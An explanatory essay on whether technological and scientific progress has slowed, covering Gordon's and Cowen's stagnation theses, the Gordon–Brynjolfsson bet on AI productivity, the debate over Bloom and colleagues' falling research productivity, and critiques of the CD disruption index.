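Earlier predictions of exhaustion are also a reason for caution about Gordon's. In 1938, the American economist Alvin Hansen feared that slower population growth and a shortage of great new industries would bring lasting stagnation, but the fastest growth in Gordon's simple series came later, in 1950–64. Hansen's failed prediction is only weak evidence against Gordon's, because Hansen was worried about too little investment and spending, while Gordon's stagnation, as Nordhaus points out, concerns the economy's capacity to produce.

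Gordon expects slower technological progress, as does the economist Tyler Cowen, who calls the period since about 1973 the great stagnation. He complains that some critics accuse him of declaring technological change over. His figure of 1.20 per cent is close to the 1.38 per cent of the earlier slow years. In 1999 he made a bolder prediction, writing that the surge of 1913–72 was a unique event that neither his generation nor the next would see repeated. So far he has been right, since TFP growth in the 1994–2004 boom stayed well below the rate of 1920–70.

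The productivity forecast has been less accurate. American labour productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year in 2007–19 and by more than 2 per cent a year on average between 2020 and 2026, the latter figure according to *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A*, a Greek-language Philenews article on AI and work.

### Gordon on AI

Gordon has a bet on the question with Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who expects AI to raise productivity quickly. According to the post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year, on average, from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser will pay $400 to charity. Growth of 1.5 per cent would win Gordon the bet, even though it would exceed the 1.20 per cent he forecast for the whole economy.

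Brynjolfsson was ahead in 2026, but the bet only measures productivity and cannot show what caused the recent pickup. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

In an interview for Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), Gordon said of AI, "It's not going to be a revolution." He expected it to raise productivity less than electricity or computers had, and he doubted it could automate enough tasks to make much difference to the whole economy. He added that smartphones and apps were minor compared with the change from horses to trucks or from trains to aircraft.

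His more recent comments suggest a larger effect. Philenews reports his prediction that AI will transform or eliminate about a third of American white-collar occupations within five years. He compares AI to Excel, which in the 1980s eliminated bookkeeping jobs before it created better-paid ones for financial analysts, and warns that such a transition can take years. An occupation can change a lot without producing much more, so the prediction does not strictly contradict his doubts about productivity. But it is hard to reconcile with his argument that digital technology affects only a narrow part of life, since white-collar work extends across most of the economy.

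## The great stagnation thesis

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, agrees with Gordon that the great inventions of the industrial age had produced most of their gains by the 1970s, but he expects the slowdown to end. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that Americans had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit", gains that took little effort relative to their value, and had used up most of it by about 1973.

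### Land, schooling and technology

Cowen's low-hanging fruit consists of free land, the spread of schooling and easy technological gains. More land could raise output without better methods. Cowen and the British researcher Ben Southwood point out in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (2019) that American farm workers once outproduced European ones partly because each had more land, at a time when American science may have been behind. Schooling brought the largest gains while many able children were still leaving early. Cowen told National Review (2011) that the students whom schools still fail are harder to teach and gain less, so further progress is hard "precisely because we've done so well in the past."

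Of the three causes, land and education explain little of the 1973 break, which leaves technology to explain most of it. Settlers had taken most of the good American farmland by about 1900, too early to explain the break. Gordon found that education contributed about as much to growth after 1970 as before, and growth in the official TFP series still slows even though the series excludes the effect of schooling.

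Cowen used median family income, the income of the family in the middle of the distribution, to illustrate the slowdown. In a review for the Cato Institute, David Henderson quotes Cowen's calculation that the median would have been over $90,000 by 2011 if it had kept growing at its earlier postwar rate. In replies to critics, reported on Econlib (2011), Cowen insisted that the median family was better off than thirty years before, but had gained less than in the thirty years before that.

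Henderson objected that output per person had grown faster than median income since 1973. If five families earn $50,000 each and one of them receives the whole of a $50,000 increase, average income rises by 20 per cent and the median does not change. Slower innovation should slow the growth of both. A second Econlib (2011) post concluded that the stagnation was a "Great Redistribution", and that immigration and changes in marriage and family structure might explain it better than a shortage of inventions.

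The objection to using median income as evidence is a good one, but output per person is also biased. It kept growing partly because women moved into paid work, and GDP counts their wages without subtracting the housework they gave up. Cowen and Southwood report that unpaid household services were worth about 37 per cent of GDP in 1965 and 23 per cent in 2017. Adding them to GDP would lower annual growth over those years by roughly 0.2 percentage points. TFP is better evidence for Cowen's thesis than either measure because the distribution of income and the number of earners don't directly affect it.

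### A plateau with an end

In Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020), Cowen recalls his 2011 forecast that the stagnation would end, probably within twenty years, once institutions reorganised around the internet. He thought the internet was the next great technology and had already arrived, but that most institutions were treating it as an add-on. Gordon expects slow growth until 2040 and thinks the internet's main effect on productivity is already over. Continued slow growth into the late 2030s would contradict Cowen's forecast and match Gordon's.

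They also disagree about institutions, which Gordon considers too stable to explain the timing of the great inventions. In the Niskanen Center's *Reviving capitalist dynamism, with Tyler Cowen* (2024), Cowen says the main cause of the slowdown was the exhaustion of a general purpose technology (one on which many later inventions build), namely fossil fuels and the machines that ran on them. But he also lists many aggravating factors, including excessive regulation, the retreat from nuclear power and poor funding of science.

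### Physical limits, regulation or lost ambition

Other writers treat one of these secondary causes as the main one. Peter Thiel, the technology investor to whom Cowen dedicated his book, is known for complaining that people were promised flying cars and got 140 characters, the maximum length of an early tweet. American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* summarises his view as a "social" theory, in which faster innovation is physically possible but regulation, bureaucratic science and the decline of meritocracy prevent it.

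The essay contrasts Thiel with Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scholar of energy who thinks slow progress is the historical norm. Smil emphasises scale, since engineers can store a bit of information in an ever smaller object but cannot shrink a passenger or a tonne of wheat. Crop yields, transport speeds and energy efficiency improved by 1 to 2 per cent a year, or 1.65 to 2.7 times over fifty years, while computing density grew by about 35 per cent a year. At that rate, density would have multiplied about three million times. The essay's figure of ten billion, for processor performance, would require growth of 58 per cent a year. Vehicles also have to overcome drag, which rises roughly with the square of speed, so doubling the speed takes about four times as much energy per kilometre.

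Both theories can explain why, as the Progressive Policy Institute and others have observed, digital technology has been transformed while the physical world looks much as it did in 1970. Governments regulate aircraft, reactors and drugs far more heavily than software, but software also doesn't have to overcome drag or weight. Separating the theories requires comparing the same technology under different rules. If Thiel is right, costs should jump when rules tighten, and places with lighter rules should pull ahead. If Smil is right, performance should level off at about the same point everywhere, close to a limit that engineers can calculate.

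In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), the engineer J. Storrs Hall supports the social theory with energy data. Energy use per American rose for generations, then stopped growing in the 1970s. Hall blames regulation and public hostility to technology, and argues that cheap, abundant energy would have made machines such as flying cars practical. But energy use is a poor measure of what people get from energy. Better bulbs, for example, can give a household more light with less electricity. The oil shocks of the 1970s also gave people a reason to save energy. Hall therefore needs evidence that regulation blocked energy projects that customers would have paid for.

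People may also have become less willing to attempt hard things. Cowen takes this possibility seriously, and in December 2020 he worried that Americans would retreat into "former sloth and complacency" once they had been vaccinated. Construction puzzles him most, because its measured productivity has fallen for decades. He suggests that talented people have gone into software and finance instead, and that home buyers who look only at the monthly payment put little pressure on builders to cut costs. He also mentions local government, so his example involves regulation as well as incentives.

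The clearest sign of weak incentives would be legal, technically possible projects that nobody tries until someone offers a prize or a guaranteed order. The Covid-19 vaccines come close to this. Experts had told Cowen to expect a vaccine in four or five years, perhaps ten, but the American government paid for doses in advance and companies delivered within a year. However, the developers also had a new method, messenger RNA, and regulators worked unusually fast. The episode shows that vaccine development had been slower than it needed to be, but not which obstacle mattered most.

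### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the strongest example for Thiel and Hall's argument because it was a working alternative to fossil fuels. *American Affairs* emphasises that the United States replaced its Atomic Energy Commission, which was supposed to build the industry, with a Nuclear Regulatory Commission meant to make it safe. The essay accepts that reactors had practical drawbacks but considers them minor compared with political opposition and alarming news coverage.

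France faced the same physical constraints, yet built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. This suggests that political choices largely determined how much nuclear power each country got. Cowen expects the same of new reactor designs, which he thinks will spread in Africa and South Asia but may never reach his part of Virginia. Measuring how much regulation mattered would require cost data, ideally for one reactor design before and after a rule change, with wages and materials held constant.

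The French example also weakens the case that the retreat from reactors caused the stagnation. If it had, France should have escaped, but TFP in the euro area, of which France is a large part, has been falling behind American TFP since the mid-1990s. A reactor that produces electricity at about the same cost as a coal plant makes the air cleaner but does little for productivity. Hall would need to show that lighter rules would have made nuclear electricity much cheaper than electricity from coal.

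### Cowen and Southwood's survey

Most of these arguments concern the economy, but science might be advancing even if little of it reaches the market. Cowen and Southwood therefore surveyed direct measures of scientific progress as well as economic ones. They concluded that progress has slowed per person and in percentage terms, while most measures of total progress are still growing well.

Life expectancy provides some of their more convincing evidence. Like Gordon, they find that Americans have gained years of life only about half as fast since 1950 as in the half-century before. These are absolute gains, so the slowdown isn't just a result of dividing by a larger base, as it may be for TFP. Yields of maize, rice and wheat are growing by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent a year, below the 2.4 per cent needed, by one estimate, to feed the world in 2050. They found a slowdown even in computing, where the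 time between generations of chips lengthened from about two years to four after 2014.

The number of scientists was growing by more than 4 per cent a year. Cowen and Southwood count this growth as a cost of progress rather than as progress. They regard falling output per researcher as perhaps the strongest sign of a slowdown, though they think the best-known estimates exaggerate the fall.

World output, however, has recently grown by 3 to 4 per cent a year, faster than in earlier centuries. New technologies also reach other countries sooner, with an average delay of 69 years for railway freight but six for the internet. Much of this growth came from countries such as China adopting existing technology, which Thiel distinguishes from creating something new. Cowen and Southwood reply that China had to discover how to reform without losing political control, and that nobody has managed to copy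 this. That knowledge may well be valuable, but growth from catching up slows as a country approaches the technological frontier.

They suggest two causes for the slowdown. If general purpose technologies are exhausted, each new invention matters less to its users, and faster growth may require another such technology. If science has become too bureaucratic, each discovery takes more people and paperwork, and better organisation could help. They see signs of both and warn against expecting the productivity slowdown to end soon.

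### Has the stagnation ended?

Fifteen months later, Cowen was more hopeful. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the Great Stagnation over?* (2020), he quoted a list of recent advances that included a messenger RNA vaccine, a SpaceX launch and the language model GPT-3, and commented, "We are not there yet". The next month he judged that the stagnation was almost certainly over in the biomedical sciences, though not clearly elsewhere. A panel on which he sat in 2021 broadly agreed that it was coming to an end, according to Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?*

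Cowen also thought TFP growth might reach 5 per cent or more in 2021, but warned that a few good years would not prove a lasting change. He added that TFP can miss gains from science, because when a vaccine lets people go back to work, the gain appears in the statistics as more labour. TFP did surge after the pandemic, but Federal Reserve researchers cited by Fortune (2026) found that it had barely grown since.

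By January 2024, Cowen was dating the stagnation from 1973 to about 2016 or 2017. When his interviewer suggested that the economy might be coming out of it, he answered, "Out of it, not coming." His main evidence was the vaccines and AI, supported by a short run of high productivity figures. The end date is hard to defend, since the vaccines came three or four years later and TFP growth was weak throughout 2007–19. His standard of evidence had also changed. In 2011 he discounted the internet because most of its benefits did not appear in GDP or median income, but he now gave the vaccines credit for the lives they saved.

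Productivity figures have since given him some support. His February 2026 Marginal Revolution post, *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics*, quoted Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with 1.4 per cent a year over the previous decade. These figures measure labour productivity, not TFP.

Cowen expects AI to raise growth only modestly. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a speech in May in which Cowen predicted that AI would raise American growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year, which would double the economy in 28 years instead of 35. He expects government, higher education, health care and non-profit organisations, which make up 40 to 50 per cent of the economy, to adapt very slowly. In an interview for Sana's *AI will change everything, just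 not all at once*, he compares the effect to the late 1990s, when better software and inventory management raised productivity growth by about half a percentage point. He accepts that AI is a far better technology than those, but thinks that people's ability to adopt it will determine the pace of change.

In his most recent statement on the subject, an article for The Free Press from around the start of August 2026, Cowen wrote that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. He thought the technology's foundations would survive even the bankruptcy of a major AI company. This is compatible with his growth forecast, because a technology can improve quickly while the institutions that might use it change slowly.

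### If policy can stop progress

Cowen's forecast of 2.5 per cent is one percentage point below the rate that Kurzweil mocked as too low in 2001. Cowen also predicts a single rise, after which growth would continue exponentially at a constant rate, so his forecast does not support the claim that the growth rate keeps rising.

If regulation or weak incentives caused even part of the stagnation, the broad thesis has a more basic problem, because exponential growth then depends on political and social conditions that the theory leaves out and is not a law. Kurzweil expects pressure to build for a new method as the old one nears its limit, but much of the rich world turned away from nuclear power even though it was available when oil became expensive in the 1970s. He also expects people to spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, but they may not if the law forbids it or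 nobody wants to take on the project.

A defender of the law of accelerating returns could answer that it applies to the world as a whole, because one country's ban only moves progress elsewhere. France's reactors fit that answer, but it holds only if some country with the necessary skill and money always chooses differently. The productivity slowdown reached western Europe and Japan as well as the United States.

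The same reasoning makes long-term forecasts of slow growth less certain. People can repeal a rule or reorganise a research agency much faster than they can find a new source of energy, so the more of the stagnation Thiel's theory explains, the sooner the stagnation could end.

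## Whether research is becoming less productive

Cowen and Southwood regarded falling output per researcher as perhaps the strongest sign of a scientific slowdown. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published the best-known estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that it took more and more researchers to keep chips, crops and the American economy improving at a steady percentage rate. If they are right, a technology can improve exponentially for decades even as it becomes much harder to improve.

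### Turning spending into researchers

Research productivity is a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers producing it. If 100 researchers improve a machine by 2 per cent a year, and twenty years later the same annual improvement requires 200 researchers, research productivity has halved.

The available figures often record research spending rather than the number of researchers. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) therefore divide spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. A laboratory that spends $10 million when that income is $50,000 has 200 effective researchers. If its spending later quadruples to $40 million and the income doubles to $100,000, it has 400, so its research effort has only doubled.

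Correcting research spending only for inflation would bias the result, because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy. A team of constant size would cost more each year and so would seem to become less productive, even if it achieved the same percentage improvement every year. Dividing spending by the wage also roughly adjusts for talent, because less able researchers should earn less and so add less to the total.

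Many growth models assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. Kurzweil's model of computing has the same structure, but its input is spending on computation rather than on research. An 18-fold increase in that spending should therefore make growth 18 times as fast.

### Moore's law

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a continuously compounded growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year.

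The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors made up 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 per cent in 2010. Much of the company's later research therefore had little to do with shrinking transistors. When Bloom and colleagues weight each company's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents, they find an eightfold fall. A broader count gives a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one young company.

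This evidence is consistent with the constant form of the narrow thesis, because chips did improve exponentially. But it undermines Kurzweil's expectation that growing expenditure would make each doubling faster, because a huge increase in research only kept the doubling time of transistor counts roughly constant. In *Scientific stagnation*, Gwern describes a similar and common objection to the singularity, which is that rising difficulty may cancel out an exponential increase in computing power.

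### Crops, medicine and companies

The table shows some of the estimates in the working paper. "Effort" is the effective number of researchers, except for cancer and heart disease, where it is the number of publications.

| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity | Average change a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | down 18-fold | −6.8% |
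| Maize yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | down 52-fold | −9.9% |
| Maize yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | down 12-fold | −6.2% |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | −0.6% |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | down 4.8-fold | −5.1% |
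| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | down 25-fold | −7.2% |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | 3.8-fold | down 9.2-fold | −11.1% |
| US economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | down 41-fold | −5.1% |

Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year. The narrower measure of research covers cross-breeding and genetic modification of seeds, and the wider one adds work on pesticides and herbicides. The choice of measure makes a large difference to the trend in research productivity for maize and reverses it for cotton. The 2020 abstract says that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", but in the working paper's figures cotton is an exception on one of the two measures.

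For medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimate how many years of life people gain when fewer die of a particular disease, and divide by the number of publications about it. In 1985, each publication of a cancer trial was associated with a gain of more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people. By 2006, the gain was just over one year. But cancer research productivity had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so starting in 1985 makes the decline look steeper. Publication counts are also a poor measure of effort, because scientists may write more papers about the same amount of work.

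The company figures cover publicly traded American firms that report research spending. Among the 469 firms observed over three decades, only 12 per cent increased their sales growth per effective researcher. This is the weakest evidence of the set, because a firm's sales usually grow more slowly as it becomes large, regardless of its research. The sample also leaves out firms whose sales shrank, although the decline is still about eightfold when Bloom and colleagues include those firms and count their growth as 1 per cent.

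### Do new fields make up for old ones?

Each of these cases follows an existing technology or company. Research on each might become less productive while people keep opening new fields where discoveries are easy. Kurzweil makes much the same argument about successive paradigms, and Bloom himself told Tyler Cowen in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down. In his view, the open question is whether enough new fields appear to compensate.

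Bloom and colleagues use figures for the whole economy to test whether research is becoming less productive, because total factor productivity (TFP) should reflect new industries as well as old ones. They measure research effort by intellectual property investment in the national accounts, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films. Effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, so the United States must double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

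Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two in this decline (41 ÷ 23 ≈ 1.8), and the 23-fold increase in research effort accounts for the rest. Even if the official statistics missed half of recent growth and none of the growth in the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold. The estimate of effort, which does not depend on TFP, is therefore more important to check.

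The few researchers who open new fields might still be as productive as ever if all the additional researchers went into improving existing products. Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely, since more people would normally go into such rewarding work as the population grows.

Research productivity fell faster in the chip industry than in the economy as a whole, but chips also improved far more. On the working paper's estimates, each doubling of transistor density lowers research productivity by about 13 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for each doubling of TFP. By this standard, chips are the easiest technology in the study to keep improving, and their research productivity fell so quickly because companies improved them so much.

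### The burden of knowledge

One proposed cause of a fall in research productivity is the burden of knowledge, an idea the economist Benjamin Jones put forward in 2009. As discoveries accumulate, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can study for longer or master a narrower field, and narrow specialists then need to work in larger teams. According to Bloom and colleagues, Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams were growing.

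Both trends fit his explanation, but each has other possible causes. Employers may demand more qualifications than the work requires, and expensive equipment or cheap communication can make teams larger. Direct evidence of specialisation, such as inventors moving between fields less often, would be harder to explain in these ways.

Longer training cannot account for much of the decline by itself. Someone who begins research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses five of forty working years, or an eighth. Bloom and colleagues estimate that aggregate research productivity fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s, so if the burden of knowledge is the main cause, most of its effect must come through specialisation. This is possible in principle, because if a discovery that once took one well-read person now takes four specialists, output per researcher drops to a quarter.

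### New drugs

People often cite the pharmaceutical industry as proof that research has become harder. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a few dozen new drugs a year, and the number showed little trend between 1970 and the early 2010s. Over roughly the same period, the effective number of researchers in the industry rose ninefold. Approvals per effective researcher had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered somewhat, leaving them down by a factor of five in 2014. Approvals per dollar, unadjusted for inflation, fell more steeply because researchers' wages also rose.

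Several mechanisms could produce this decline. Chemists may have found the easiest drugs first. A new drug also has to improve on those that doctors already prescribe, and regulators may ask for larger and costlier trials. The first two would make discovery itself harder, but a government could change the third. The recovery after 2007 suggests that the decline is not inevitable.

Drug approvals are a crude measure of output, because only two or three of each year's new drugs succeed commercially and the count gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one. But Bloom and colleagues use the number of drugs approved each year, rather than a percentage growth rate as in most of their other cases, so this result does not depend on the assumption that has attracted the most criticism.

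### A constant percentage as the yardstick

The assumption is that each idea improves a technology by a constant percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how much the result depends on it. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors to a chip, the industry would have produced more than a million times as many ideas a year in 2014 as in 1971. Since it had 18 times as many researchers, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold.

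Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues measure growth inconsistently. Bloom and colleagues count years gained for life expectancy but percentage gains for crop yields and TFP, although all three have grown roughly in straight lines. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006 under another definition, in which each additional year of life takes more ideas than the last.

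In a reply that Guzey and colleagues print with their essay, Bloom and his co-authors accept that ideas have no natural unit. They say their subject is exponential growth, and they concede in the working paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. They add that linear growth strengthens their case, because if even linear progress requires an exponential increase in research, exponential progress must require more still.

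The reply is convincing about exponential growth, which is also what the broad thesis claims, but it does not justify telling the public that ideas in the ordinary sense are running out. Still, measuring progress in absolute instead of percentage terms matters less for the economy than for chips. If American TFP has gained about the same absolute amount each year since the 1930s, as Philippon's linear trend implies, absolute research productivity has fallen by about as much as research effort has risen, which is 23-fold instead of 41-fold. For chips, a fixed number of transistors is a strange unit of progress. An extra 1,000 was a large gain on a chip with 3,500 but would be imperceptible on one with billions.

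Guzey and colleagues go further and reject TFP as a measure of innovation. They note that it fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, and that Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. These examples show that TFP can move for reasons unrelated to technology, particularly over a decade or in a single badly performing country. They are a weaker objection to a comparison in which most of the change comes from the number of researchers.

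Guzey and colleagues' last challenge concerns Moore's law. They start with the eightfold increase in effort that Bloom and colleagues get from the patent weighting, and halve it by assuming that semiconductor research now serves many purposes besides denser chips. They then assume that the average researcher became a quarter as productive because the best engineers moved into software, and that ageing companies waste half of their researchers' effort. These adjustments reduce the required number of researchers to half its 1971 level. Only the patent weighting rests on industry data, and they themselves find it implausible that the number stayed constant. The exercise shows that the 18-fold figure is imprecise, but the trend would reverse only if the figure contained several large errors in the same direction.

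### Are researchers less able than they were?

Bloom and colleagues use wages to correct for differences in researchers' talent, which assumes that pay reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues doubt that it does so closely enough. Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he co-founded Apple. That was about a fifth more than the $20,516 earned by the average man with a degree, but Wozniak was surely more than a fifth better than the average graduate at designing computers.

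Dividing by the average graduate's income can also overstate the increase in effort. If universities admit more students and the average graduate becomes less able, graduates' average income rises more slowly than the pay of someone of constant ability. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report similar results when they use GDP per person instead.

The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this expansion drew in people with less aptitude for research. They infer ability mainly from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had lower earnings than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. In their model, the average researcher's ability fell by 49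 per cent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

If the average researcher is about half as able, the effective number of researchers is about half the head count, and the eightfold fall in research productivity since the 1960s would shrink to about fourfold. The part of the decline caused by lower average ability should stop once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce, so Ekerdt and Wu think earlier economists were too pessimistic. With this adjustment, a broad class of models predicts a long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high.

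Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence that doesn't depend on wages. They compared two American surveys of young people, begun in 1979 and 1997, and found that those who became scientists and engineers had lower aptitude scores in the later survey, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Among patents granted in the same year, those by inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received roughly 40 per cent fewer citations than those by inventors who started in the 1980s. They point out that the newer inventors had less experience, and that the burden of knowledge may have made early experience less valuable. Falling ability and a growing burden of knowledge can therefore produce the same pattern in patent data.

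### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything that stops an invention from raising output also lowers their measure of research productivity. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measure ideas separately, using patents. They linked 45 years of patents to the records of all American firms that hold them. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and patenting showed no systematic decline after adjusting for the amount of research. The relationship between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that remained after adjusting for patents declined.

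In Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, Karthik Tadepalli argues more broadly that inventors are as productive as ever and that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. If seed companies kept breeding better varieties but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues would record a fall in research productivity even though the research had succeeded.

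Tadepalli relies on *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper. By his account, it shows that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50 per cent since 1977, though the ratio varies too much to be sure that it rose at all. Breakthrough patents per dollar roughly tripled, on the text-based measure that Kelly and his co-authors developed.

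Tadepalli cites work by Ryan Decker and others as evidence of the failure of markets. They found that productivity inside the average firm grew as fast as before, but that less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of the loss of competition to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has established why this happened.

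His explanation fits some of the evidence better than the rest. A badly functioning market could slow the growth of TFP or of a company's sales. It cannot easily explain why the same increase in transistors takes so many more engineers, because the transistors are on the chip whether or not the best manufacturer wins customers. The same is true of drug approvals, which come before a drug reaches the market. In the aggregate figures, slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two of the fall in research productivity. Markets would need to have become more than twenty times worse to explain why a 23-fold increase in effort did not speed up growth.

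The larger doubt is whether patents are a good measure of ideas. A patent does directly record something new that a firm thought worth protecting. But firms also patent to obstruct competitors, and the changes in patent law that make patents per person hard to interpret also affect patents per research dollar. Patents per research dollar fell for decades before they rose, and Griliches reviewed research on that decline in 1994. A change in patenting habits would explain the reversal more simply than ideas becoming harder and then easier to find.

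Counting breakthrough patents partly addresses the complaint that recent patents are trivial. The number of breakthroughs per dollar can rise even though Ekerdt and Wu find fewer per inventor in later generations. They compare inventors within the same year, so a rise common to all inventors would not appear in their results. But a breakthrough score measures how much a patent's wording anticipates later patents, not how much the invention raised output. Tadepalli reports that the stock market now puts a lower value on the average patent. He takes this as a sign that markets reward good ideas less, but investors would also value patents less if the ideas had become smaller.

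Patents are therefore a reasonable measure of what research departments produce, but not of ideas as Bloom and colleagues use the term, where each idea improves technology by a constant percentage. Fort and colleagues report a steady relationship between the growth of patents and the growth of productivity. If that relationship holds over the long run, a firm that wants steady productivity growth from its inventions has to keep increasing its patents by a constant percentage. If the number of patents per researcher is stable, the number of researchers then has to grow exponentially. Fort and colleagues dispute the claim that inventors have become less inventive, but their results are compatible with the claim that exponential growth requires more and more inventors.

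## Whether papers and patents are becoming less disruptive

Some scholars argue that research has changed in kind as well as become harder. They say that new papers and patents now mostly extend earlier work, whereas in the past they more often replaced it. Their main evidence comes from the consolidation-disruption (CD) index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017. The index is calculated from citation records alone.

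### Scoring a paper by its successors

If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors can cite it and ignore them. If it builds on them, later authors will tend to cite them together. The index turns this idea into a number between −1 and 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, write it as:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

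F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Studies often count papers from the first five years after publication.

Suppose a work cites two earlier papers, and five later papers cite the work, at least one of those earlier papers, or both. The last column of the table shows what happens if a database is missing the work's reference list.

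| Later paper | What it cites | Counts as | With the reference list lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | the work only | disruption (F) | disruption |
| D | the work and its first predecessor | consolidation (B) | disruption |
| E | the second predecessor only | neither (R) | drops out |
| CD index | | (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4 | 4 / 4 = 1 |

Papers like E pull the score towards zero. If fifteen more of them appeared, the score would fall to 2/20, or 0.1, even if citations to the work itself stayed the same. According to *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026), the count of these papers seems to dominate the index in practice, and some researchers leave it out.

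Small changes to a reference list can also change the score. If the author had not listed the first predecessor, D would count as disruption and the score would double to 0.8. *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026) notes that this sensitivity has led several researchers to question the index.

### The reported fall

Funk, Michael Park and Erin Leahey published the best-known result in 2023, in *Nature*. They studied 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. Sobkowicz (2026) writes in *Below the Surface* that the average score fell by about 90 per cent for papers and, from 1980, 80 per cent for patents.

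The size of the fall depends on the database. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, a literature review by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites one study in which the average paper's score fell by 99 per cent, from 0.134 in 1945 to 0.001 in 2016, and another in which it fell by two-thirds, from 0.09 in 1950 to 0.03 in 2016. Percentages are a poor guide here because the index can be zero or negative, so a change from 0.04 to 0 counts as a fall of 100 per cent.

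### Papers that seem to cite nothing

Holst and colleagues found that a bug in the plotting software had dropped the top bar of two histograms in the 2023 paper, hiding 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. Park and his co-authors had still included these works in their averages.

Most of the hidden works seem to score 1 because the databases failed to record their references. Any cited work with no recorded references automatically scores 1, as in the last column of the table. The 2023 study took its papers from Web of Science, a subscription database, so Holst and colleagues used a free alternative called SciSciNet. There, 97 per cent of the papers with a score of 1 have no recorded references, as do 78 per cent of such patents in the patent data. But when they opened a random sample of the original documents, 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents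 did have references.

Such records are more common in older data, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves, even if citation habits don't change. When Holst and colleagues removed every work with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. This test is a little too strict, since it also removes any work whose score of 1 was correct.

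These records have a large effect on the average score. Each scores 1, and they make up 4.3 per cent of the Web of Science papers, so they add roughly 0.043 to the average. The original authors later gave the average paper's score as 0.040. If both figures describe the same sample, the remaining 96 per cent of papers must average slightly less than zero. Among patents, works with a score of 1 contribute 0.049 to an average of 0.123, or about two-fifths.

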